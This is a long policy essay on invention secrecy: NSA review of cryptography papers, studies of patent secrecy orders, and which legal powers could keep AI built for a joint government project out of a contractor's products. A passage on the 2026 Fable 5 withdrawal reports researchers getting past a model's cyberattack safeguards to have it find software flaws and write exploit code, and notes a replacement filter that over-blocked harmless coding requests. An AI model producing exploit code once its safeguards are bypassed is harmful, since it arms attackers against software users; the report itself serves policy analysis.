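Congress never made the review compulsory, contrary to Davida's prediction. By 1982 authors had submitted about 46 papers. The NSA saw a security problem in only two, and in both cases it reached an agreement with the authors. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a fair share of researchers seem to have cooperated. The agency also helped to get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application by Shamir, who thanked it.

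These results are weak evidence of whether the system could have stopped a dangerous paper, because hardly anyone submitted one. The NSA still worried about what it called a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough. Its author might not submit it, and even if he did, the journal's reviewers would be reading it at the same time.

### The British found it first

British government codebreakers had already invented public-key cryptography in secret. James Ellis, who worked for the intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973 that was essentially RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman would publish two years later. GCHQ kept all this secret until December 1997.

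Meanwhile the MIT inventors, who worked outside the government, received a patent in 1983 and founded a company to sell their method, which became widely used to protect internet purchases. Johnson notes that the American government later used the technique to exchange keys in its secure telephone, the STU-III. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* reports that the NSA admitted Diffie to its Cryptologic Hall of Honor in 2020.

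British secrecy kept the people it bound silent in public for more than two decades, but it did not stop researchers at MIT from finding Cocks's method only about four years after he did. After 1977, his employers could keep secret only the fact that they had already known it. They probably lost little money, since an intelligence agency was unlikely to have started a software company. A private contractor in the same position would have lost the chance to profit from its discovery, as competitors patented and sold it.

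### Why did suppression fail?

The evidence that publicity got the orders lifted is mixed. Press reports brought Davida's order to Inman's attention, and without them it might have lasted much longer. Yet the patent office lifted the order on IBM's cipher after four weeks without any campaign. Publicity probably mattered most in Nicolai's case. Inman had requested that order despite hearing the technical objections to it. Spread spectrum was no better known in October than in April, but by October the inventors had gone to the press.

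Once a senior official reviewed a case, the NSA had a reason to back down if the knowledge was already public. Davida's material was already in print, as IBM's had been, and Nicolai had combined familiar techniques. The public-key papers contained new ideas, but they appeared in print before the agency could act.

A lack of government funding only partly explains the NSA's limited control over this research. Davida and Hellman had NSF grants, and the NSF and the Office of Naval Research together paid for the work on RSA. But these agencies wanted the results published, and until the end of 1980 the grant terms gave the NSA no power over the recipients.

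William Friedman's career shows how much an agreement to keep secrets can matter. Friedman, the government's leading cryptologist, made nine inventions between 1933 and 1944. The government thought two of them too sensitive even for a secret patent application, and four others were still under secrecy orders in 1980. Because of this secrecy, he could not sell those inventions to companies or foreign governments, and Congress paid him $100,000 in 1956. Friedman had accepted the restrictions of his job as a government employee, but Davida and Nicolai had made no such agreement.

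The government also had little legal power to suppress the work. A secrecy order required a patent application, and the Justice Department doubted that the export rules could stop an American from publishing. A law like the one for nuclear information, which Inman said he would have liked, might have delayed the Stanford and MIT papers. But it would not have bound foreign mathematicians, and separate teams in Britain and the United States had found the same methods within a few years of each other, so a stronger law would probably have given the NSA only a few more years.

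### Export controls on products

The government controlled finished products more successfully than ideas. An American company needed permission to sell strong encryption abroad, and it could not ignore the rules as easily as a professor could ignore Meyer's letter. In the 1990s many companies exported software with 40-bit keys because the government readily approved it. A 40-bit key has 65,536 times fewer possible values than a DES key, so the 1998 machine that found a DES key in 4.5 days on average would have found a 40-bit key in about six seconds.

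Microsoft and other companies wanted to sell their best security products overseas, while the NSA and the FBI argued publicly for limits, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997). Foreign customers could increasingly buy encryption elsewhere, so the controls cost American companies sales without keeping strong ciphers from the rest of the world. By the late 1990s the NSA itself supported looser rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). In January 2000 the government began letting companies export most retail encryption products, with keys of any length, after a technical review.

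## Does invention secrecy work, and what does it cost?

Secrecy orders seem to keep new ideas out of print, and they also reduce later invention that builds on earlier work. Economists have estimated these effects in two studies, one of orders from the Second World War and one of orders on patent applications filed between 1982 and 2000. Neither study measured whether secrecy kept an invention from a foreign government, which is the orders' main purpose.

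### Choosing secrets in wartime

The larger study, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022), covers the roughly 11,200 secrecy orders of the Second World War. The heads of the patent office's 65 examining divisions sent applications that seemed to concern national defense to a new War Division. Staff from four bodies read them there: the Army and Navy's patent board, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the main agency for wartime research contracts. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war and whether the information could help the enemy.

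Secrecy orders were much easier to impose than to lift. A recommendation from any of the four bodies was enough to impose one, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in effect.

About one in 25 wartime patent applications received a secrecy order, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. The wartime share was far higher in some fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, 45% of those in cryptography were secret at some point, as were 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber.

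Nearly all the remaining orders ended together in the general rescission of November 30, 1945, after the agencies had 90 days to list the ones they wanted to keep. An order on an application from July 1940 could last more than five years, while one on an application from June 1945 could last only about five months. This let Gross compare long and short periods of secrecy whose length depended mostly on the filing date.

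The reviewers had picked out unusually important inventions, so he could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. Secret patents were eventually cited in later, related patents more than one and a half times as often as the typical patent from the same field and year, which would have suggested that secrecy made inventions more influential.

Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, about three-quarters of the total. By 1979, 6,353 of them had become patents. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret much longer. He also collected applications that the reviewers had considered and cleared.

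### Fewer inventions built on the secret ones

Gross checked whether any later patent, through 1979, cited each invention. He compared secret patents with others from the same class and filing year, controlling separately for whether reviewers had examined them. The table shows how long an order delayed a patent and the percentage-point change in the secret patents' chance of being cited from its 1940 level. "Contractors" are those that did research for OSRD.

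| Filing year | Extra years until patent | Change since 1940, non-contractors | Change since 1940, contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | – | – |
| 1941 | 2.3 | +2.6 | −5.0 |
| 1942 | 1.3 | +4.8 | −1.6 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +8.6 | −4.0 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +6.9 | −2.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +12.9 | −1.6 |

Among non-contractors, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to be cited than patents the reviewers had cleared, while those filed in 1945 were about 6 points more likely. The orders of 1945 hardly delayed patents, so the 1945 gap presumably reflects how much more promising the secret inventions were to begin with. That advantage disappeared under the secrecy applied to 1940 filings. Overall, 86% of non-contractors' patents received at least one citation, so the total change of 12.9 points is nearly 15% of the average.

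Only the changes for 1943 and 1945 are statistically clear, but two other comparisons support the result. Patents that reviewers considered and cleared show no similar pattern. Firms' citations of their own earlier patents also show none, which makes sense because a firm does not need a publication to learn about its own invention.

The result could be misleading if reviewers became choosier during the war, because the later secret patents would then have been better. Gross found little sign of this. The share of reviewed applications that received an order rose from about 25% in 1941 to 40% in 1945, which suggests that standards loosened, if they changed at all. A more serious problem is that patents did not list citations until February 1947. Inventions that built on the cleared patents before then are missing from the data, so Gross may have underestimated the loss.

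The loss seems to have been temporary. Patents that stayed secret longer were less likely to be cited by patents filed three or four years after them, but the difference faded among patents filed later. Gross describes this as a missing generation of follow-on invention. Engineers eventually caught up with the secret ideas, but the improvements they might have made in the meantime came later or not at all.

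### What firms did next

Firms that received many orders also changed what they patented. Gross studied 476 patent owners that had patented before the war and received at least one order during it, comparing their prewar and postwar patenting in each technology field. With prewar patenting taken into account, non-contractors whose wartime applications in a field had all been secret were about 40 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than those with almost none secret. The difference was still about 26 points in 1956–1960. It was largest for owners with fewer than 20 prewar patents, and some owners stopped patenting altogether for a time.

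These owners may have stopped research in the affected fields, or kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks they more likely stopped, because small firms reacted most and he would expect large firms to switch to trade secrets more readily.

The 40-point figure may overstate the effect of secrecy, because the firms with the highest secrecy rates were probably those that seldom applied for patents. A firm whose only wartime application was suppressed has a secrecy rate of 100%, while a firm with one order among 20 applications has a rate of 5%. Since the sample includes only firms that had patented before the war, many of these occasional inventors might have stopped patenting anyway. The estimate for owners with at least 20 prewar patents is smaller and not statistically clear.

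Gross's most direct evidence about sales comes from Du Pont, which had more patents and more secrecy orders than any other American chemical manufacturer. He searched five editions of its product catalog, from 1938 to 1955–56, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from patents that never went to review appeared in the catalog. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly.

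This suggests that secrecy delayed sales by a few years. The 1946 gap is unsurprising, because the orders had ended only in November 1945 and Du Pont needed time to bring products to market. The terms came from chemical patents in general, so Du Pont may have held back its own inventions or sold fewer that belonged to others. Customers may also have had substitutes. One company's catalogs cannot show how much money anyone lost, and a chemical is easier to find in a catalog than an improvement inside a machine.

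### Why were contractors different?

Secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations of inventions by OSRD's contractors. A lack of data is unlikely to explain this, because the estimate for 1945 is precise enough to rule out an increase as large as the 12.9 points for non-contractors. The evidence on contractors' patenting is less conclusive. Unlike other firms, they did not pull back from patenting in individual fields, but the estimate for whether they patented at all is too imprecise to show a difference.

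Permission to share inventions may explain part of the result. Contractors could ask to disclose a secret invention to other trusted firms, especially military suppliers, so the engineers most likely to improve it may already have known about it. The government also paid for research that contractors could not yet sell elsewhere, which gave contractors less reason to abandon a field than firms with only civilian customers.

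The contractors in the sample had also received secrecy orders in an average of more than three fields where they had patented before the war, compared with about one for the other owners. A company with several lines of research can more easily absorb the loss of one. Gross's categories are rough, because a company that sold equipment directly to the Army or Navy counts as a non-contractor if it did no research for OSRD.

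Secrecy can still cost contractors money. The citations measure how other inventors used an idea, and a contractor can lose civilian customers even if its invention later becomes influential.

### Did the secrets stay out of print?

To test whether the orders worked, Gross tracked the spread of new technical words. He identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed from 1940 to 1945, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples. He then counted how often these words appeared each year in the full text of other patents and in the books scanned by Google.

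Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents followed the same trend as the use of other new words. It jumped in 1945 and stayed higher through at least 1955. In books, words from patents that reviewers had considered and cleared showed no such jump. One would expect this pattern if the government had kept the ideas out of public view.

But secrecy orders were only one of several controls that ended or loosened in 1945. The government had also classified its own research, and many engineers had been too busy with war work to write books. The end of the war could have caused much of the jump even without secrecy orders. Word counts also can't show what foreign governments knew. A spy could have passed on a radar design without the word "radar" appearing in any American book.

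### Secrecy orders from 1982 to 2000

A second study, *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024), avoids the peculiarities of a world war because it covers patents filed between 1982 and 2000. It started with 2,542 that had been under secrecy orders. In its main sample of American-owned patents, the average order lasted 4.1 years and the longest lasted 23.

Nobody can cite a secret patent, so the economists studied the older patents on which the secret invention had built. They matched inventions at two levels. Suppose an inventor applies in 1986 for a patent on a radar antenna, cites a 1980 antenna patent (A), and receives a secrecy order. The economists first look for an ordinary application from 1986 in the same class. Suppose it cites a different patent (B). They then keep A and B only if they share a class and year, both have American owners or both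 have foreign ones, and they had received the same number of citations when the order began.

Suppose A and B each had three citations at that point. If A gains two more while the order lasts and B gains four, secrecy may have prevented two follow-on inventions based on A. Engineers could read B's public application and see where its technology might lead, but they could not do the same for A.

The real comparison used 505 older patents like A and 1,244 like B. Both groups had averaged 2.81 citations before the orders. While the orders lasted, the first group averaged another 2.33 citations and the second another 3.72. After adjusting for other differences, the economists estimated a loss of 1.35 citations, which is about 40% of the average for the whole sample and about 36% of the second group's average. The estimated loss is 29% with a statistical model designed for counts and 50% with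 stricter matching, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its exact size.

Lifting the orders did not make up the loss. In the following five years, the patents that had led to secret inventions gained an average of 1.34 citations, compared with 2.51 for the others. This effect lasted longer than the one Gross found, though he measured citations of the secret inventions themselves.

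The economists' main analysis covers only 297 of the 2,542 secret patents, mostly because they excluded inventions without a close match and orders shorter than three years. They also could not include inventions still under secrecy orders, which may be the most sensitive. The results apply best to inventions that the government eventually released and that built on technology other people were already using.

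Selection is still a concern, because two antenna patents may look equally promising in 1986 even though one leads toward a narrow military use and the other toward mobile phones. The economists tested for this by looking at orders that lasted less than a year. These should have made little difference, since applications were not public until the patent was granted, which typically took about 23 months. The economists found no detectable effect, which supports their interpretation. However, inventions that the government released so quickly were probably less military than the rest, so the test does not rule out selection.

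### Missing inventions or missing patents?

Citations may have fallen because engineers kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, either because they feared secrecy orders or because they were already under them. De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore counted citations by Defense Department research contractors separately from all others. While the orders lasted, citations by contractors fell by about 27% of their average, and citations by others fell by about 72%. If fear of secrecy orders had caused the decline, citations by contractors should probably have fallen more, because contractors knew the system best.

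The fall also appeared in patent classes where none of the secret patents had been filed, at about 38% of the average, so hidden follow-on patents are unlikely to explain all of it. The contractors' smaller loss fits with Gross's finding, although Gross's contractors owned the secret inventions and these were engineers who might have built on related work. They may have learned about some of that work through other classified projects.

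Citations are also an imperfect record of who learned what, especially in Gross's period, when patent examiners added most of them and might cite an invention that the new inventor had never heard of. This matters less for Gross's purposes, because a citation still shows that a similar invention followed. De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared the texts of patents and found about 24% fewer closely similar inventions while the orders were in force. Gross's count of new words in later patent titles also suggested a loss from longer secrecy, but it included very few words from secret patents.

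### Is the security worth the lost inventions?

Secrecy that keeps foreign engineers from learning about an invention also keeps American engineers from improving it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that citations from American patent owners more than 1,000 kilometers from the older patent's owner fell by about a third, with no clear fall among those within 500 kilometers. People nearby may have heard about the work through colleagues, while people farther away may have depended more on published documents.

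An engineer in another country may be in the same position as a distant American, so this is indirect evidence that the orders can slow foreign competitors. But the economists excluded foreign citations from their count, so they did not test whether the orders had that effect. A foreign intelligence service also has other ways to learn about an invention. The economists' conclusion that the Invention Secrecy Act "effectively achieves its intended outcome" is therefore too strong. They showed that secrecy reduced American follow-on invention, which is a drawback of the law, but only inferred that it hid the technology from enemies.

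Nobody has a comparable number for the benefit of secrecy. To estimate it, researchers would need to know what a foreign military would have built with the information and how soon it would have found the same thing on its own. The benefit could easily outweigh a few lost patents when the invention is a working design for a better weapon. But if foreign engineers are about to discover the invention anyway, secrecy gains the government little time, and American engineers still lose the chance to build on the work.

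The length of an order also matters. An order that ends before the patent office would have published the application should do little harm to other inventors, although the owner may still lose customers. This is a good reason to review orders early and seriously. The wartime rule instead prolonged orders, because one agency could impose secrecy but all four had to agree to end it.

At the current rate of orders, the loss to the whole economy is probably small, even if the loss around each invention is large. The wartime program was much bigger, but Gross found that the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war. He thinks the overall damage may have been limited, although he had no similar group of unaffected fields for comparison.

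### Secrecy for economic security

In 2012, a U.S. House subcommittee instructed the patent office to ask about using secrecy orders to protect economic security. The subcommittee was concerned that the office usually published applications after 18 months but took about three years to decide on them. In between, foreign companies could read an application, design around the invention and "seize markets" before the American inventor had raised money. The subcommittee wanted the United States to benefit first from its own inventions.

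Even IPWatchdog (2012), a patent law website that fiercely criticized the proposal, acknowledged the problem, noting that applications that went through an appeal took more than seven years on average. But it argued that secrecy orders would destroy the reward for the most valuable inventions, because competitors could freely copy them.

Others made similar objections. *IP Groups Tell US Not To Keep Valuable Patents Secret* (Davis, 2012) reported that two leading intellectual property groups said the plan would stifle innovation and hurt the economy. *University groups oppose PTO proposal* (Research Professional News, 2012) reported that groups representing research universities also opposed it. Gross summarizes warnings from lawyers' and patent owners' associations that companies would lose technical information, move research away from the patent system, and be unable to sell inventions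 that a buyer could easily examine and copy. Officials had similar worries in August 1945, when they discussed whether to continue secrecy in peacetime.

Inventors already had a milder form of secrecy available. They could ask the patent office not to publish an application until it granted the patent, as long as they did not apply abroad. Written Description's *Patent Publication & Default Rules* (2012), a blog post about a study by the economists Graham and Hegde, reports that only 7.5% of applications from 2001 to 2005 used this option. Most inventors evidently did not value secrecy enough to give up foreign patents for it, though some might have wanted it if they had had to give up less. The office also offered faster examination for a fee, aiming for a final decision within 12 months.

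*Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for "Economic Security"*, a post on the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy blog, argues that an inventor is usually the best judge of an invention's worth and has the strongest reason to protect it. This argument is good if the government only wants to help inventors make money, but weaker if the inventor's interests differ from the country's. For example, an inventor might gladly license a new battery to a foreign manufacturer even if the United States would then lose a new industry.

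To act on that difference, officials would have to recognize valuable inventions at the application stage. The wartime reviewers had some success at this, judging by how often the inventions they chose were later cited. But they were looking for military uses, and their success meant that secrecy fell on inventions that other engineers particularly wanted to build on. An economic program would probably have the same effect across far more industries.

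Economic secrecy orders could also hurt American companies abroad. The patent office warned that the owner of an invention under such an order might be unable to export products that used it. If the order lasted more than a year, the owner would also lose the right to use the American filing date when applying for foreign patents. A foreign company that independently developed the same invention could then apply first and keep the American inventor out of the markets that the subcommittee wanted to protect.

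## Which legal powers could keep project-derived AI out of a contractor's products?

States that jointly fund an AI project could restrict most of what a contractor takes from it, mainly through contract terms and classification. Secrecy orders would add little, because an AI company seldom needs a patent to sell its product. Export controls can take a model off the market within hours, as happened in June 2026, but they depend on who receives a technology, regardless of who paid to develop it.

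### The parts of an AI capability

Suppose a company trains a model for a joint project to find and repair flaws in the software that runs power stations. The company also sells a coding assistant to the public, and it has learned a lot from the project that would improve the assistant.

The model weights are the easiest part to reuse, because the company can copy the file. The training data might include the states' secret reports of real flaws and examples the company collected itself. The code trains and runs the model and includes the safeguards that block dangerous requests. The training methods are choices such as which examples to use, what order to use them in, and how to reward a good repair. The staff know all this and also remember what didn't work.

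If the company copied the weights into its assistant, it would transfer the whole skill at once. With only the method, it would have to rebuild the skill using its own data and computers. An engineer who moves from one team to the other may bring only a good guess about what to try first.

The table shows how far each power extends to these parts under US law.

| | Secrecy order | Classification | Contract terms | Export control |
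|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hardly, since a list of numbers is not normally patentable | If the company made them for the government or they contain classified information | Yes | Transfers to foreigners |
| Training data | Hardly | If the government supplied or paid for it | Yes | Controlled technical data only |
| Code | Only what a patent application describes | If the company wrote it for the government | Yes | Controlled software only |
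| Training methods | Only what a patent application describes | If the company developed them for the government | Yes, but a breach is hard to prove | Controlled technical data only |
| Staff know-how | Only what a patent application describes | Classified facts only | If the staff sign too | Controlled details told to a foreigner |

### Why a secrecy order would do little

The U.S. Code allows a secrecy order only on an invention in a patent application, so an AI company can avoid one by not applying for a patent. It usually sells access to a model over the internet, so customers see the model's answers but not the method behind them. An AI method is therefore even easier to keep as a trade secret than the Navy's wartime paint, because anyone who bought the paint could have analyzed it.

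The states might try to close this gap through the contract. If it gave the US government title to inventions made for the project, the government could file the patent applications itself and then have the patent office impose secrecy orders on them.

Even so, a secrecy order forbids disclosing an invention but not using it. A company that runs a secret method in its own data center and sells only the output might not be disclosing anything. The order would cause more trouble inside the company, where employees might need permission to learn about the method, but a small team with permission could still use it to improve the coding assistant.

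### Classified weights

Classification is more useful to the states because it restricts use as well as disclosure. Officials could classify the weights, code and methods that the company produces for the project, but generally not the model it had before it.

A project would probably start from the company's commercial model, and the company might train that model's weights further on the secret flaw reports. The original weights would remain an ordinary commercial product, but the new ones could contain parts of the reports that a skilled user might extract. Because nobody can find and delete just the affected weights, officials would probably have to classify the whole new file.

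In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the US Defense Department was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train models on classified data. Companies had previously been allowed to run their models on such data but not to train them on it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the department would keep ownership of the data, only company staff with clearances would have access, and the first tests would use unclassified material. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the models trained this way would be separate versions for military use.

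Owning the data does not necessarily mean owning the resulting weights. The company might well keep title to them, as contractors usually do with their inventions, but title would have little commercial value if the weights were classified and could run only in approved facilities. If the states want to keep the weights out of other products, where the only copies are kept probably matters more than who holds title. A contract could require that the files never leave government computers.

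Training methods are harder to classify. The engineers might discover in the secure environment that training a model on examples in a certain order makes it much better at repairing code. That discovery may contain nothing from the flaw reports, and unless the project's classification guide covers it, they can use it in the coding assistant immediately. But officials have to write the guide before anyone knows what the engineers will find. If they cover every improvement in training, they may classify techniques that the company's commercial team was about to discover.

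### What a contract can add

Contract terms can fill many of these gaps because they don't depend on secrecy. A company can promise not to use project weights, data or unclassified methods in its products for several years, to keep its project and product teams separate, and to delete its copies when the project ends. It could also promise that its public models will refuse certain tasks the company learned to perform through the project.

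Government buyers already negotiate over how models behave. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records released after a lawsuit to report that the Pentagon wanted a military tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". The states could use the same kind of term to require more refusals in a civilian tool.

A contract binds only those who sign it, so the states would need the same promises from subcontractors, employees, and any affiliate that sells the company's products. An engineer who leaves for a competitor can take unclassified know-how there, and California, where many leading AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

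A company can also refuse to sign. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, would not loosen its restrictions on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Trump administration labeled it a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, according to Toh and Mullins's *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026). Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that a California judge called the designation unlawful retaliation in August. But in September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

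A joint project would probably involve similar bargaining, although it would restrict what a company could do with its own models, whereas that dispute was about what the government could do with them. In May the Pentagon announced deals with other suppliers to put AI from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX on its classified networks, according to *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026). Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. But it was still struggling to remove Claude from important systems. States with several capable bidders could insist on strict terms before the work starts, but they would have much less leverage once they depended on one company's model.

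### The short-lived rule on model weights

Before 2025, export controls on AI mainly covered chips. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced models to the list of controlled technology. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, more computing than nearly any model of the time had used. It also limited how many advanced chips companies could send to particular countries.

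The Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, saying it was bad for American innovation. It promised a replacement but didn't make clear what form it would take, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The Diffusion Rule would not have kept project-derived abilities out of a contractor's products. It would have required a license to send the weights abroad, but a contractor can keep its weights on American computers and sell access over the internet. The contractor could therefore have put the project's weights into its coding assistant. The rule was better suited to protecting weights from foreign governments and companies.

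### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department went much further in June 2026, using export controls to restrict access to a running model. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

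The government and the company disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the flaws minor and said other public models could find them without any trick.

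On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone that night. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow weakness should not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

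The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The filter sent blocked requests to an older model. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

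Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from an attacker. The government may have been more concerned about what else the same trick would unlock, which nobody could have known on June 12.

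### Is using a model an export?

The letter's legal basis was shaky. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. Such a letter takes effect without public notice or comment. This one relied on a rule about military intelligence and a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule concerns users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter covered all foreigners. The letter also did not explain what military intelligence use the models would serve.

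The larger problem is whether a foreigner who types a question into a model has received an export. Weights are the clearest case. If Anthropic gives a foreign employee in San Francisco access to the weights, it has probably released the technology to that person, which counts as an export. An ordinary customer, however, never receives the weights or the code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release of it.

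The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the responses. Access can therefore transfer some of a model's ability without anyone copying a file, and Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that, for ordinary software, the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States covers source code, which people write, but not object code, which computers run, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code. This is a good argument about the existing text but less persuasive as policy, since distillation may be far easier than rebuilding a large program from its object code.

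Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, thought the legal framework was at least "facially plausible". He also suggested that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled cyber tool. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than banning all foreign access, but Lutnick's letter targeted the models as a whole. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

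In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether he had judged other models by the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

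The department dropped the controls before any court ruled on the theory. Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, had sued on June 23 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*), and the government gave it what it wanted a week later. Officials have also ended challenges to secrecy orders by giving challengers what they wanted before a court ruled.

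### From a voluntary program to a license

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary framework under which companies could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. After the withdrawal, refusing to take part looked riskier. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release it widely. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

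Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing without published standards or a law from Congress. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but objects that officials could use unpublished rules to reward friends and punish critics, and it points to the administration's long fight with Anthropic. The government can reply that a company may release a dangerous model in a day, while Congress and the usual rulemaking take months or years. That is a good reason for a temporary emergency power, but not for keeping the framework secret, as it still was in October when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

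A government with this much influence over releases could use it to protect a joint project, by withholding approval of the coding assistant until the company showed that the assistant contained nothing from the project. But no statute expressly authorizes refusal on that ground, and a company that sued might win. Conner also lists it as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The other states in a joint project would presumably want an answer before funding it.

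### A blunt tool for a contractor's products

In the Fable case, an export control stopped domestic sales, but only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. Companies have a strong reason to become able to do so. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Under a similar order, a contractor with reliable nationality checks could lose its foreign customers but keep selling project-derived abilities to Americans.

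The control also applied to whole models. Anthropic lost every use of Fable, from legal research to routine programming, because officials objected to what the model could do with software flaws. If only that ability had come from a joint project, an export control would have restricted much more than the company gained from the project.

The negotiated result was more precise. Fable came back with the disputed behavior mostly blocked and nearly everything else intact, so customers got a weaker version of the same technology, much as General Instrument's civilian customers got a sonar with wider beams. But the sonar physically lacked the narrow beams, while Fable's weights still contained the blocked ability, so the filter works only as long as nobody finds a way around it.

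Publication also weakens export controls, because the rules generally don't cover software that its owner has already made widely available. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The states would therefore want the contract to forbid publication from the start.

### Should AI research be secret like nuclear research?

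Some people in Washington have discussed a much broader power, which is to classify whole fields of research. The investor Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI if necessary. Andreessen did not name the officials and opposed the administration's AI policy, so his account is weak evidence of an actual plan. Still, the idea has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, which policy researchers have suggested as a model for AI.

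A law of that kind would treat certain AI information like Restricted Data, no matter who paid for the work. The main difficulty with ordinary classification is proving where a method came from. If the coding assistant suddenly became much better at repairing software, the company could say that its commercial team had made the discovery independently, and officials might never be able to show otherwise. Under such a law, they would only need to show that the assistant used a listed method.

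Supporters can also argue that such a law need not end commercial AI. SILEX's owners kept developing their uranium enrichment process after the government classified it, and an AI company could similarly sell its model's answers while keeping the weights secret. If stealing one file of weights would let an enemy run the world's most dangerous model, it may be reasonable to protect that file like a weapon design.

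A rival can learn more about a model from its answers than about a centrifuge from enriched uranium, because it can train its own model on those answers (distillation). A training method also has far more uses than a way of enriching uranium. The same method might improve a cyber weapon, a coding assistant and a program that reads X-rays, so a list of restricted techniques broad enough to block the first use could interfere with the others. George Davida made this objection to controls on cryptography in 1980, and it applies at least as well to AI.

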